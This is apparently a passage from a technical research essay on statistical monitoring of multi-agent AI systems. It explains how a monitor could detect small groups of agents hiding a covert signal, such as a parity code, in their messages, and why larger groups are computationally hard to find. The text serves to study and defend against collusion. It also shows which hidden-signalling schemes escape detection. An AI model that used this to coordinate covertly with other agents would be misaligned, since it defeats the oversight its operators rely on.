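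Parity is unusually hard to detect for a monitor that starts from the wrong group, because a triple with two of the three right agents picks up none of the signal. When a signal instead raises the mean of each affected message separately, a group that contains most of the right agents picks up most of it, and Choi and colleagues show that the second moment depends on how much two randomly drawn groups overlap. Since a partly correct triple picks up nothing from parity, the formula above has the same form as the one Addario-Berry and colleagues obtain for sets with no members in common, even though triples of agents overlap heavily.

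Having fewer candidates does reduce the number of rounds needed. If the monitor could narrow 19,600 triples down to 100 without using the rounds it will test, and without discarding the right one, it would need about 470 rounds instead of 770. Shortening a list of sets can sometimes make detection much harder, as Addario-Berry and colleagues show by constructing examples. They prove that this can't happen if the full list is symmetric, as the list of all groups of one size is.

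### Correlated scores and the permutation test of the maximum

A permutation test of the maximum can improve more on Bonferroni's correction when the scores are correlated. Suppose the 20 features in the earlier example include word counts, character counts and other measures of length that nearly always rise and fall together. Many of the 156.8 million tests then repeat one another, but Bonferroni's correction still adjusts for all of them. The permutation test accounts for the repetition without the monitor having to model it.

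1. Compute the score of every candidate group and keep the largest, which is called the scan statistic.
2. Shuffle each agent's rounds separately, keeping all the features of a message together. Recompute every group's score and again keep only the largest.
3. Repeat the second step 999 times, and raise an alarm if the real maximum is among the 50 highest of the 1,000 values.

If the features duplicate one another, so do their scores, and the largest shuffled score is lower than it would be for 156.8 million unrelated tests. With 20 identical features, the threshold falls to the one for 19,600 tests, and the number of rounds drops from 1,270 to 770. With one bit per message and parity as the score, there is almost no reduction. For kernel scores such as dHSIC, the reduction is somewhere in between, because they include pairwise dependence and so the 48 triples that contain a given pair of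 agents have related scores.

The permutation test of the maximum, like any shuffling test, produces too many false alarms if honest agents share a changing task or if rounds depend on earlier ones.

Shuffling separately for each group and then applying Bonferroni's correction takes far more computation than using the maximum score from each shuffle. Phipson and Smyth show that if b out of m shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(m + 1). To pass a threshold of 0.05/19,600, which is 1 in 392,000, a triple needs about 392,000 shuffles. Testing all the triples this way takes about 7.7 billion score calculations, compared with fewer than 20 million for the maximum with 999 shuffles. *permApprox* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that B permutations can only produce p-values on a grid of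 multiples of 1/(B + 1).

Reporting b/m instead gives a p-value of zero for any score that beats all the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth warn that with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any real effect, and no correction would remove them. In a search of 19,600 triples with 1,000 shuffles each, a monitor using b/m would wrongly flag about 20 triples. When the honest baseline really is a set of fair coins, the monitor can skip the shuffling and calculate each p-value from the binomial distribution.

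### The largest score and the average score

Taking the maximum discards the scores of all groups but one. If many groups are signalling weakly, their combined evidence might be strong even though no single group stands out, and a monitor can use that evidence by adding the scores. If only one triple is signalling, however, adding the parities of M triples requires M times as many rounds as testing that triple alone. The triple contributes no more to the sum than it did by itself, while the sum's standard deviation under the honest baseline is √M times that of one parity. In the running example, the monitor would need 196 × 19,600, or about 3.8 million, rounds.

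If A triples have equal biases of the same sign, their contributions add up and the number of rounds needed for detection falls by a factor of A². Biases of opposite sign cancel. Squaring each triple's total parity before adding prevents this and gives a version of the chi-square test. The table shows roughly how many rounds each score needs for an 80% chance of an alarm, at a 5% false-alarm rate, when all the biases have the same sign.

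| Signalling triples among the 19,600 | Largest score | Sum of parities | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with bias 0.2 | 770 | 3.8 million | 12,400 |
| 16 separate ones, with bias 0.2 | 290 | 15,000 | 780 |
| 1,000, with bias 0.02 | 7,700 | 380 | 1,240 |

Lin's notes report a similar reversal for a million hypotheses. Bonferroni had about 94% power and chi-square about 6% when there were four strong effects, but with 2,400 weak effects, Bonferroni's power was about 6% and chi-square's about 66%. In the weak-effects case, the largest score probably came from a hypothesis with no effect.

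The choice therefore depends on what the monitor expects. Three agents splitting a message among themselves belong in the top row. The bottom row would fit a habit that spread weakly through a whole population of agents, and a sum can find it without identifying anyone. (A median over triplets, like Riedl's, is even less sensitive than a sum to one signalling group.)

Higher criticism is a compromise between the two. For each significance level in some range, the monitor counts the tests that are significant at that level and compares the count with the number expected by chance. At the 1% level, about 196 of 19,600 tests would be significant by chance, with a standard deviation of 14, so 250 would be a large excess even if no single result were convincing on its own. The monitor's score is the largest excess at any level in the range, measured in standard deviations.

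According to *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010), in the limit of many tests, the maximum is optimal only when effects are very rare, at most about M^(1/4) among M tests. In the same limit, higher criticism can beat it when the number of effects is between M^(1/4) and √M. For 19,600 triples, these thresholds are about 12 and 140, though 19,600 is too few tests to take them literally.

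This comparison assumes that all the effects are equally strong. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, let the strengths vary and found that the max test is then optimal in the middle range too, if very strong effects are at least as common as they would be under a normal distribution. When strong effects were even more common, a modified version of higher criticism could have very low power. If covert signals among agents differ widely in strength, testing for the strongest one is a reasonable default.

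Unlike an average of parities, an average of likelihood ratios can be dominated by one group with a high value, even among thousands, because a likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the evidence. Lin's notes compare this average to a softened maximum. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, averaging likelihood ratios has the same power as Bonferroni for large M, and it can also benefit when several groups carry a signal.

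Chan and Walther (2011), *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, covers the detection of a raised stretch of unknown length in a noisy sequence. The maximum likelihood ratio was optimal only for the shortest stretches. The average likelihood ratio was optimal for all longer stretches and only slightly worse than the maximum for the shortest. If the maximum uses a single threshold for all lengths, the many short stretches make that threshold higher than the few long ones need. The maximum seems to need a different threshold for each length to detect them all optimally.

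When there are no good estimates of which groups are likely to collude, Rose and colleagues suggest giving each of the 2^n − n − 1 groups equal weight. But among 50 agents, nearly nine in ten of these groups have between 20 and 30 members, so small groups receive almost no weight in total. A Bonferroni search that treats all groups equally needs 2,140 rounds to find a triple with a bias of 0.2. If the monitor first divides the 5% significance level equally among the 49 possible sizes, and then among the groups of each size, it needs only about 990 rounds. This raises the threshold for groups of middling size, which seems worthwhile if small conspiracies are more plausible than ones that involve half the agents.

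Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against every possible colluding subgroup. They think there probably isn't one, because the best choice would depend on how many groups collude and how clearly. Their experiments support this view. They scored agents' internal activations in several kinds of task, and no statistic they tried was best in all of them.

### Checking after every round

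All these figures assume that the monitor fixes the number of rounds in advance and tests once. Someone overseeing running agents would prefer to check continually and stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Checking an ordinary p-value after every round doesn't work, because it will eventually drop below 5% by chance even if every agent is honest.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. For a single triple, the monitor can start at 1 and multiply by 1.2 after every round with a parity of +1 and by 0.8 after every round with a parity of −1. If the parity is a fair coin flip in each round, the expected wealth stays at 1.

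By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often it checks or how long it runs.

To search all triples, the monitor runs one bet per triple and averages the 19,600 wealths. The average of e-values is an e-value, however they depend on each other, because its expected value is the average of their expected values. The largest of many e-values is generally not an e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis can be far above 1. If the alarm is set to go off when the average reaches 20, a single signalling triple needs a wealth of about 20 × 19,600 = 392,000 to trigger it by itself.

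If the triple's parity is +1 in 60% of rounds, the logarithm of its wealth grows by

0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 = 0.0201

per round on average. Since ln 392,000 is 12.9, the alarm comes after about 640 rounds on average. The wait varies a lot, and it takes about 820 rounds before the chance of an alarm reaches 80%. A fixed-length test that also knew which direction the parity favoured would need about 730. The monitor gives up some certainty about how long detection will take, in return for being allowed to stop early. If it doesn't know the direction, it can split its money between the two possible bets on each triple, which adds about 34 rounds to the average.

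The size of the bet matters more than its direction. If the true bias is 0.1 and the monitor bets as though it were 0.2, the expected growth is

0.55 · ln 1.2 + 0.45 · ln 0.8 = −0.0001,

and the wealth never builds up, even though the signal is real. Betting too little is safer. A monitor that multiplies by 1.1 and 0.9 when the true bias is 0.2 still raises an alarm, after about 860 rounds on average. Dividing the money among several sizes of bet protects against both errors at a modest cost, since splitting it five ways delays the alarm by at most about 80 rounds relative to the best of the five, at a true bias of 0.2.

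A monitor that uses a kernel test or some other score with no convenient likelihood ratio can convert p-values into e-values. Rose and colleagues describe a family of conversions,

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The monitor can test each new batch of rounds separately and multiply the e-values, as long as every batch's p-value is valid given the earlier batches. Multiplying also overcomes the limit on how small a permutation p-value can be. A triple that scores higher than all 999 shuffles in a batch gets an e-value of about 15.8, and five such batches in a row bring the product above 392,000. The method needs fewer shuffles but usually more rounds, because each batch has to be long enough for the triple to stand out in that batch alone.

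## Why finding the group takes so much computation

Among 50 agents, searching for a group of five with a parity bias of 0.2 takes only a third more rounds than searching for a triple, but it requires scoring 108 times as many groups. As groups get larger, the number to score grows much faster than the number of rounds needed, until computing time alone limits which groups a monitor can look for.

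In the simplest version of the problem, the monitor records one bit from each of n agents in every round. Either all the bits are independent fair coin flips, or one unknown group of k agents has a parity bias ε and there is no other dependence. The monitor has to decide which is true and, if there is a group, identify its members.

The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to k · log n / ε², while the number of groups grows roughly as n^k. The table assumes 1,000 agents, a bias of 0.2, a Bonferroni correction and a computer that scores a billion groups per second.

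| Group size | Candidate groups | Rounds for 80% power | Time to score every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166 million | 1,270 | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 1,870 | 2.3 hours |
| 7 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 2,410 | 6 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3,170 | 8 million years |

A thousand such computers would finish the groups of seven in a little over two days, but the groups of ten would still take 8,000 years. Longer feature lists make even smaller groups impractical to search. With 20 features per message, each group of five has 3.2 million combinations of features, so the search takes about 840 years instead of 2.3 hours. The number of rounds rises only to about 2,680.

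Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for groups of three but not for groups of ten. Learning theorists have long asked whether a cleverer method could find the group with much less computation.

### Learning a parity with noise

Learning theorists call this problem learning sparse parities with noise. A learner receives examples, each with n fair random bits and a label. The label is the parity of k of the bits, except that noise flips it with probability η. The learner must identify those k bits.

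Gopalan, Levin and Wieder (2019), in *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution*, connect learning noisy parities to the search for unexpected dependence in data, which they study for uses such as anomaly detection. They treat the label as one more bit, so the k relevant bits and the label form a group of k + 1 with a parity bias of 1 − 2η, and no other set of bits is dependent. Any method that finds hidden groups can therefore learn noisy parities, so it must take at least as long as the fastest method for learning them.

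Conversely, finding the group can be treated as a noisy parity problem. Suppose the monitor picks one member of the hidden group and uses that agent's bit as the label. The other agents' bits are fair and independent, and the label equals the parity of the remaining members' bits in a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of rounds. This is a noisy parity with η = (1 − ε)/2, or 0.4 for a bias of 0.2. The monitor doesn't know who the members are, but it can try each agent's bit as the label in turn, so the two problems differ in difficulty by a factor of at most about n.

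"Noisy k-XOR", also called sparse parity with noise, is a different problem with a confusingly similar name. Each sample reveals the parity of only k randomly chosen positions in a hidden string of n bits, and the task is to recover the whole string or to detect that it exists. A monitor instead sees all n bits in every round, and the secret is a small group of them. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) treats the two problems as separate variants.

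Results for noisy k-XOR don't carry over to the monitor's problem. Noisy k-XOR becomes much easier with about n^(k/2) samples, because by then some samples cover exactly the same k positions and can be compared directly. That threshold doesn't apply to a monitor, whose rounds always cover all the agents.

### Statistical queries

The best-understood limits apply to methods that use the data only through averages. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model formalizes these methods. An algorithm in this model requests the average of some function of a single round, such as how often agents 3 and 7 send the same bit, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. It never has access to the individual rounds. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman note in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that about 1/τ² rounds are enough to answer such a query.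 Many standard learning methods fit the model, including those that improve a guess by averaging its errors over many examples.

These methods fail on parities because a group with one wrong member shows none of the signal, as with the triples in the previous section. The monitor can't start with a poor guess and improve it one agent at a time, since no replacement reveals any signal until the one that completes the correct group.

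More elaborate queries don't get around this. Let φ be any function of one round with values between −1 and +1. If group S carries the signal, the average of φ differs from its value under the honest baseline by

ε · E[φ · χ_S],

where χ_S is the parity of S and E is the average over fair coins. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of E[φ · χ_S] add up to at most 1 over all possible groups. The difference can therefore exceed τ for at most ε²/τ² groups. For every other group, the honest-baseline value is an acceptable answer, and the query has ruled out nothing about them. To rule out all the groups, an algorithm needs at least

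C(n, k) · τ² / ε²

queries.

With T rounds, a reasonable tolerance is 1/√T, so each query can rule out at most ε²T groups. For triples among 50 agents and 770 rounds, each query rules out at most about 31 of the 19,600 possible triples, so the search takes at least 630 queries. For groups of ten among 1,000 agents and 3,170 rounds, each query rules out at most 127 groups, and the search takes at least 2 × 10^21 queries.

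This bound is proven only for statistical queries. A real monitor has the individual rounds and can compare them with one another. For instance, it can compute the sum of squared parities over all groups of size k, one of the scores from the previous section, without listing any groups. The score depends on a sum for each pair of rounds, which adds up every group's parity in one round times its parity in the other. That sum depends only on how many agents sent the same bit in both rounds, so the monitor can compute the score by counting those agents for each pair.

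This score needs so many rounds that the shortcut saves no computation. With a bias of 0.2, it needs about 12,400 rounds for triples among 50 agents. Those rounds form 77 million pairs, but there are only 19,600 triples. Larger groups also give about 4,000 pairs of rounds per possible group.

Brennan and colleagues give a general reason to expect such disappointing results. The score above is a low-degree polynomial, meaning each term multiplies only a few of the recorded bits. They prove that, under mild conditions, tests based on low-degree polynomials and statistical-query algorithms have almost the same power. They also observe that if any fast test is known for a problem, a low-degree test can nearly always solve it too, unless the problem has unusual algebraic structure. Parity has such structure, so the failure of low-degree tests here is weaker evidence than usual that no fast test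 exists.

### Gaussian elimination and noise

If the group follows its rule in every round, finding it is easy. Each of the n agents has an unknown value, 1 if it is in the group and 0 if it is not. Each round gives an equation in these values, because the members' bits always add up to an even number (or always to an odd one). Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to remove one unknown at a time, then finds the group.

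With 50 agents, after 60 rounds the chance that any other group also fits is only about 1 in 500, and solving the equations takes around 150,000 elementary steps. With 1,000 agents, the method needs about 1,010 rounds and a billion steps. The size of the group makes no difference. Solving the equations finds a perfect parity among ten agents in about a second, while an exhaustive search would take millions of years.

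Gaussian elimination adds individual rounds together, which an algorithm given only averages can't do. It therefore doesn't contradict the bound on statistical queries, which also holds for a perfect parity.

The method fails with noise because adding equations also adds their errors. Blum and colleagues show that if each equation is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, the sum of s equations is right with probability

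½ + ½ · ε^s.

With 50 agents, the later steps of elimination typically add about 25 rounds together. This shrinks a bias of 0.9 to 0.07 and a bias of 0.2 to about 3 × 10^(−18), which is too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible amount of data.

When errors are rare, the monitor can instead choose 60 rounds at random and hope that none of them breaks the rule. If 5% of rounds break it, about one batch in 22 is error-free, so a few dozen attempts should find the group among 50 agents. If 40% break it, as with a bias of 0.2, only one batch in 20 trillion is error-free. With 1,000 agents, the batches must be much larger, so even at a 5% error rate only one in 3 × 10^22 would be error-free. The classifier can also introduce errors. If it misreads 2% of the bits, a perfect parity among three agents becomes one with a bias of 0.88.

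Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer equations. Their algorithm divides the bits into blocks, finds pairs of rounds with identical last blocks, and adds each pair, which turns that block into zeros. It repeats this with the next block until only the first block is left and some of the sums have a single 1. Each stage doubles the number of rounds in a sum, so using only a few stages limits the errors. But finding enough matches takes a lot of data. Even 50 bits split into two blocks of 25 require about 67 million rounds at the start.

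For small groups, this method is much slower than exhaustive search, and its importance is theoretical. Blum and colleagues used it to learn a class of noisy parities in polynomial time, which they showed no statistical-query algorithm can do. A bound on statistical-query algorithms therefore isn't necessarily a bound on all algorithms, even when there is noise.

Gopalan and colleagues describe as folklore the conjecture that no algorithm learns a noisy parity of k bits in time n^(o(k)), which means that the exponent must grow in proportion to the size of the group. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, say that researchers expect this even when the noise is very low, and trace the idea to a 2003 conjecture by Alekhnovich that several cryptographic schemes rely on.

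A proof of the conjecture is unlikely to come soon, because it would also prove that P does not equal NP, a long-standing open problem. Checking whether a given group fits the data is quick, so if P equalled NP, finding the group would be quick too. The evidence for the conjecture is that decades of work have produced no fast algorithm and that the restricted methods provably fail.

Bounds on restricted methods can be misleading, however. For the other problem, noisy k-XOR, bounds on low-degree polynomials suggest that detection is hard at any noise level with fewer than about n^(k/2) samples. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) shows that algorithms built on Gaussian elimination succeed in part of that range when noise is low. A monitor's data will usually be much noisier than that. The conjecture also assumes that the learner can only watch. Gopalan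 and colleagues note that the problem becomes trivial if the learner can choose the inputs.

### Faster than trying every group

The conjecture allows an exponent smaller than k, and Gregory Valiant found one in 2012. His method searches for two halves of the group instead of the whole group. For ten agents hidden among 1,000, it searches for two sets of five.

1. Divide the agents at random into two sets of 500, and list every group of five within each set. Each list has about 255 billion entries.
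2. For every entry, compute the parity of its five bits in every round. This gives each entry a record of +1s and −1s.
3. Look for one record from each list that agree unusually often. If five of the ten hidden agents fell into each set, their two records have a correlation of ε. All other pairs are uncorrelated apart from chance.
4. If nothing turns up, divide the agents again. A random division splits ten agents evenly about a quarter of the time.

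Comparing every record in one list with every record in the other would take as long as the exhaustive search. But there are faster algorithms for finding one correlated pair among N random records, which is called the light bulb problem. Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* gave the first algorithm whose running time grows as a power of N that stays clearly below 2, however weak the correlation is.

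*A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen, 2015) describes an algorithm that finds strongly correlated records without comparing every pair. The algorithm first lengthens each record by multiplying together its entries from several rounds. With two rounds at a time, a true correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.04 and a chance correlation of 0.02 becomes 0.0004, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to 100. The algorithm then sorts the records into random blocks, gives each record a random sign, and adds up the records in each block. There are far fewer block totals than records, and the algorithm compares the totals by multiplying two large matrices. If two blocks each contain half of the hidden group, their totals stand out when compared, and only the records in those two blocks need checking one by one.

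The saving depends on how quickly a computer can multiply matrices. The time to multiply two N × N matrices grows as N^ω, where ω is 3 for the schoolbook method and less than 2.373 for the best methods known. Karppa and colleagues sped up the lengthening and adding, which reduced the time for the light bulb problem from about N^1.62 to N^(2ω/3), or about N^1.58. Because N is roughly n^(k/2), finding a hidden group takes time of about n^(ωk/3), or n^(0.79k). Valiant's algorithm for noisy parities has the same exponent but uses a different method.

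The next table uses the known exponents to estimate the time needed to find the ten hidden agents, again at a billion steps per second. The times are underestimates because they leave out constant factors and any extra computation needed when the bias is weak.

| How the two lists are compared | Time for N records | Ten agents among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | N² | 8 million years |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | N^1.87 | 300,000 years |
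| Alman and Zhang's approximate multiplication | N^1.80 | 40,000 years |
| Fastest known matrix multiplication | N^1.58 | 140 years |

The exponent in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because the fastest methods for multiplying matrices save time only on matrices too large for any computer. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018), which reaches the same exponent with a simpler algorithm, gives the figure for Strassen's method, which programmers do use. Alman and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, improved on that figure by using an operation that takes less computation but leaves out some terms of the matrix product and adds some wrong ones. Karppa and colleagues concede that their improvement arguably moved away from practical use because it relies more heavily on fast matrix multiplication.

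Weak signals also make these methods hungry for data. The lengthening step works only if chance correlations are much smaller than the true one, and making them smaller takes more rounds. Karppa and colleagues guarantee a time of n^((ω + δ)k/3) for a noisy parity of k bits, where δ is a small positive number of the monitor's choosing, if the number of rounds is at least

(2k + 3) · ε^(−4ω/(9δ) − 2/3) · log n.

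A smaller δ gives a faster search but needs more rounds. For ten agents among 1,000 and a bias of 0.2, an exponent of 0.9k requires about 80,000 rounds, compared with 3,170 for exhaustive search. An exponent of 0.8k requires about 10^30 rounds. The algorithm might work with fewer rounds than the proof requires, but no operator will collect anything close to 10^30.

The exponent has barely changed since 2015. In November 2023, Alman and Zhang still gave 2ω/3 as the best known exponent for the light bulb problem. For parities with a sparse secret, Mao cited two works in April 2026: Valiant's, and a 2025 paper by Chen, Shu and Zhou whose guarantees are strongest when there is little noise. Even if matrices could be multiplied in time N², the current approach would take time n^(2k/3), whose exponent still grows with the size of the group, as conjectured.

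### Training a network to find the group

A developer could try to avoid the search by training a neural network to predict one agent's bit from all the other agents' bits. Each group member's bit is a noisy parity of the other members' bits, so if the network did better than chance, the agents whose bits its predictions depended on would be the rest of the group.

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how well small neural networks learn parities. Each input had n random bits (10, 20 or 30), and its label was the parity of k of them (two, three or four). They trained 15 kinds of network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights after each batch of examples to reduce its errors. With at least one learning rate, every kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and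 faster than that for larger n.

This is impressive for networks with no built-in preference for small groups, but it isn't a fast search. Thirty bits contain only 27,405 groups of four, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The main experiments also used labels without noise, so Gaussian elimination would have needed only a few dozen examples to find the group.

For most of the training, the networks' predictions were no better than guessing, and then their accuracy rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the relevant bits get a very slightly larger push than the others from the start of training, and that this difference builds up over many steps. If the networks had been trying groups at random until they hit the right one, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Because the buildup doesn't affect the error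 rate, an operator who watches only that rate can't tell a network that is slowly finding a group from one that is learning nothing.

The bound on statistical queries still applies despite that small push. A gradient is an average over examples, so each training step amounts to a set of statistical queries. Barak and colleagues point out that if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise, gradient descent needs at least n^(Ω(k)) computational steps whatever the network's architecture, so a larger or more modern network trained in the same way has the same limit.

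Training can be much easier when one bit value is more common than the other, and several earlier studies that Barak and colleagues cite relied on this. Suppose two agents' bits are independent and each is +1 in 75% of rounds, and a third agent's bit is their product. The third bit then has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of the others, so a network or an ordinary pairwise test can find the agents one at a time. A monitor can't rely on this, because unbalanced bits can also have dependence that appears only in the full group.

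A monitor built on a language model that writes and runs its own programs could use methods other than gradient descent, such as Gaussian elimination when the parity is nearly perfect or Valiant's method when there are enough rounds. The bounds on statistical queries don't apply to such a monitor, but the conjecture does, because it covers every algorithm that only reads the messages.

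## Choosing which groups to test from recorded messages

A monitor that can't test every group has to choose a shortlist that leaves most of them out. With a good shortlist, it needs fewer rounds as well as less computing time, because the threshold is lower when there are fewer tests. But if the shortlist omits the group that carries the signal, the monitor won't find the signal however much more data it collects.

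Monitors can shortlist groups to test using smaller sets of agents that already look suspicious, scores for individual agents, or information outside the messages. They can also test larger groups, each of which contains many small ones.

### Growing groups from suspicious agents or pairs

In stepwise screening, the monitor tests every agent or every pair at a lenient threshold and then tests only the larger groups that contain the ones that passed. This assumes that some part of a colluding group looks unusual by itself.

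In a pure XOR, no smaller subset of the bits shows any dependence. In the earlier example of 50 agents and one hidden triple with a parity bias of 0.2, suppose the monitor keeps every pair whose bits are correlated at the 10% significance level and tests each triple that contains at least one of those pairs. Each of the hidden triple's three pairs passes 10% of the time, so the triple is shortlisted with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, as is every other triple. The shortlist contains about 5,300 of the 19,600 triples, and it is no more likely to include the hidden one than 5,300 triples picked at random.

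Screening single agents is just as uninformative. If the monitor keeps the agents that pass at the 10% level and tests only triples drawn from them, it tests about 20 triples on average and includes the hidden triple once in 1,000 attempts. Collecting more rounds doesn't improve these odds.

Screening works when smaller subsets of the group also carry some of the signal. Suppose each pair in the hidden triple also has a correlation of 0.1. A search of pairs alone would need about 1,500 rounds for an 80% chance of flagging at least one of the three pairs. The next table gives rough figures for using pair correlations only to choose which triples to test, then testing their three-way parity.

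| Threshold for pairs | Triples to test | Rounds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None (test every triple) | 19,600 | 770 |
| 10% | 5,300 | 700 |
| 1% | 580 | 680 |

The strictest screen cuts the number of triples by 97% but the number of rounds needed by only 12%, because the hidden triple now has to pass two tests, which offsets most of the gain from the lower threshold. The figures assume that honest bits are independent fair coins. In that case, a triple's parity is independent of whether its pairs passed, so the monitor can use the same rounds for both steps.

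### What gene searches found

Geneticists have faced the same choice for two decades. They look for positions in the genome, called loci, that affect a disease or trait, and sometimes two loci have an effect only in combination. Each person corresponds to a round, each locus to a message feature, and the disease to an outcome bit. Testing a pair of loci against a disease means testing three variables together.

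*Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases* (Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon, 2005) compares three ways to search 300,000 genetic markers: testing each marker separately, testing all 45 billion pairs, and testing only the pairs among markers that each passed a 10% threshold individually. About 30,000 markers would pass that threshold by chance. The simulated loci interacted but also had some effect individually, and all three searches used Bonferroni's correction.

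Testing all pairs was often more powerful than testing single markers, even though it involved 150,000 times as many tests. The two-stage search did not greatly outperform testing all pairs, which Marchini and colleagues attribute partly to having corrected the second stage conservatively. When the effects of the two loci multiplied, looking for either locus separately often worked better. For loci with no individual effect, only the search of all pairs could succeed. That search took about 33 hours on ten computers in 2005 for 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people.

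*Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* (Evans, Marchini and colleagues, 2006) covered many more kinds of interaction, including some with almost no individual effects. It compared two versions of the first stage, one requiring both loci to pass and the other requiring at least one. Both versions saved computing time, but neither was as powerful as testing all pairs when the loci interacted. Requiring both to pass helped only in a small share of cases. Requiring at least one to pass gave no overall gain in power, and it lost power for some unusual interactions even with a first-stage threshold as lenient as 50%.

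Tests of single loci may detect or miss the same interaction, depending on how common each gene variant is. In one of Evans and colleagues' models, a trait increases only if a person has at least one copy of a particular variant at both loci. For some frequencies of the two variants, most of the genetic variation in the trait lies in the interaction, and single-locus tests may miss it. Covert signals can behave similarly, since tests of pairs can detect an XOR of unbalanced bits.

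Real data can still favour a stepwise search. *Multiple Locus Linkage Analysis of Genomewide Expression in Yeast* reports that choosing the strongest locus first and then its best partner was more powerful than testing all pairs. The stepwise search required 6,624 models per trait instead of more than 5 million. Ionita and Man (2006), in *Optimal two-stage strategy for detecting interacting genes in complex diseases*, also found it better overall to start from one strong locus and look for its partner than to analyse the selected loci simultaneously. Both approaches need at least one locus with an effect of its own, and a monitor has no reason to expect an equivalent in messages from agents that are trying to hide their signals.

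### Scoring agents by comparing similar rounds

Relief, a family of methods common in genetics, can find some interactions without listing any groups. The monitor first chooses an outcome, such as a vote or one agent's bit. For each round, it then finds similar rounds with the same outcome, called hits, and similar rounds with a different outcome, called misses. A feature gains points when its value differs between the round and a miss, and loses points when its value differs between the round and a hit.

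Suppose the outcome is a XOR b. Changing one bit changes the outcome, but changing both leaves it the same. Two rounds with the same outcome therefore match on both bits or on neither, and if the rounds are similar, they are more likely to match on both. As a result, a and b each differ less often between a round and its hits (similar rounds with the same outcome) than between a round and its misses (similar rounds with a different outcome). Both bits therefore gain points, although neither is correlated with the outcome.

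The advantage shrinks quickly as groups grow. Suppose there are 100 bits and a round's neighbours differ from it in 40 of them, instead of the 50 expected by chance. If the outcome is a noiseless parity, the round differs from its misses at a relevant bit more often than it differs from its hits. By a rough calculation, the gap is 19 percentage points if the outcome depends on two bits, 4 points if it depends on three and 0.8 points if it depends on four.

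Simulations follow the same pattern. Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, tested 12 variants of Relief on 2,310 simulated datasets. All but one were good at finding two-feature interactions in noisy data. For a monitor, these interactions correspond to groups of three, because the outcome counts as a member. The variants differed more in how well they found three-feature interactions. The paper also cites tests with 100 features in which none of three variants could detect pure interactions of four or five features.

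A test with few features can make these methods look better than they are. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining (2017)* compared 13 methods on 2,280 datasets, including XOR rules with two to five features. Many of its datasets had only 20 features in total, and Kazemi-Nia and colleagues say this led to misleading speculation about larger interactions.

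Relief's computing time is proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of rounds. For 50 agents and 770 rounds, comparing all pairs of rounds takes about 15 million steps, roughly as many as checking every triple of agents. If the outcome is unknown, the monitor must also repeat the scoring with each agent's bit as the outcome. Relief is therefore more useful for screening many features against a known outcome than for finding three agents among 50.

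### Ranking agents by individual scores

A monitor may have a suspicion score for each agent, for example from a classifier that reads the agent's messages. If a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, the best group of a given size consists of the agents with the highest scores, because replacing any of them with other agents cannot raise the total.

Neill's linear-time subset scan (2012) uses this property. After sorting the agents, the monitor needs to check only the top agent, the top two, the top three and so on. For 50 agents, that is 49 or 50 groups instead of about 10¹⁵.

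Mohsin and Rahman use a version that compares the average score inside a group of k agents with the average outside it:

(average inside − average outside) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

The denominator makes groups of different sizes comparable. Suppose five agents have scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5.

| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 2.10 | 0.35 | 1.57 |
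| Top two | 1.95 | −0.13 | 2.28 |
| Top three | 1.40 | −0.35 | 1.92 |
| Top four | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.34 |

The monitor checks only four of the 30 possible groups of one to four agents from the five, then flags the top two agents as suspects.

Sorting agents by individual scores can't reveal a parity in their messages, because a parity isn't a sum of individual scores. In a pure XOR, each agent's bits look like fair coin flips when considered alone, so any ranking based on them is random. If three of 50 agents carry the parity, the chance that they rank as the top three is 1 in 19,600. Individual scores help here only if they come from something other than the message features that carry the parity.

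The monitor could use the agents' internal activations to choose which groups to test. An agent that sends a covert signal may represent a secret goal or work out a code while it writes, even if its message looks ordinary. This method requires access to every agent's activations, which rules out agents that run on closed models behind another company's interface.

### How well activation scores find colluders

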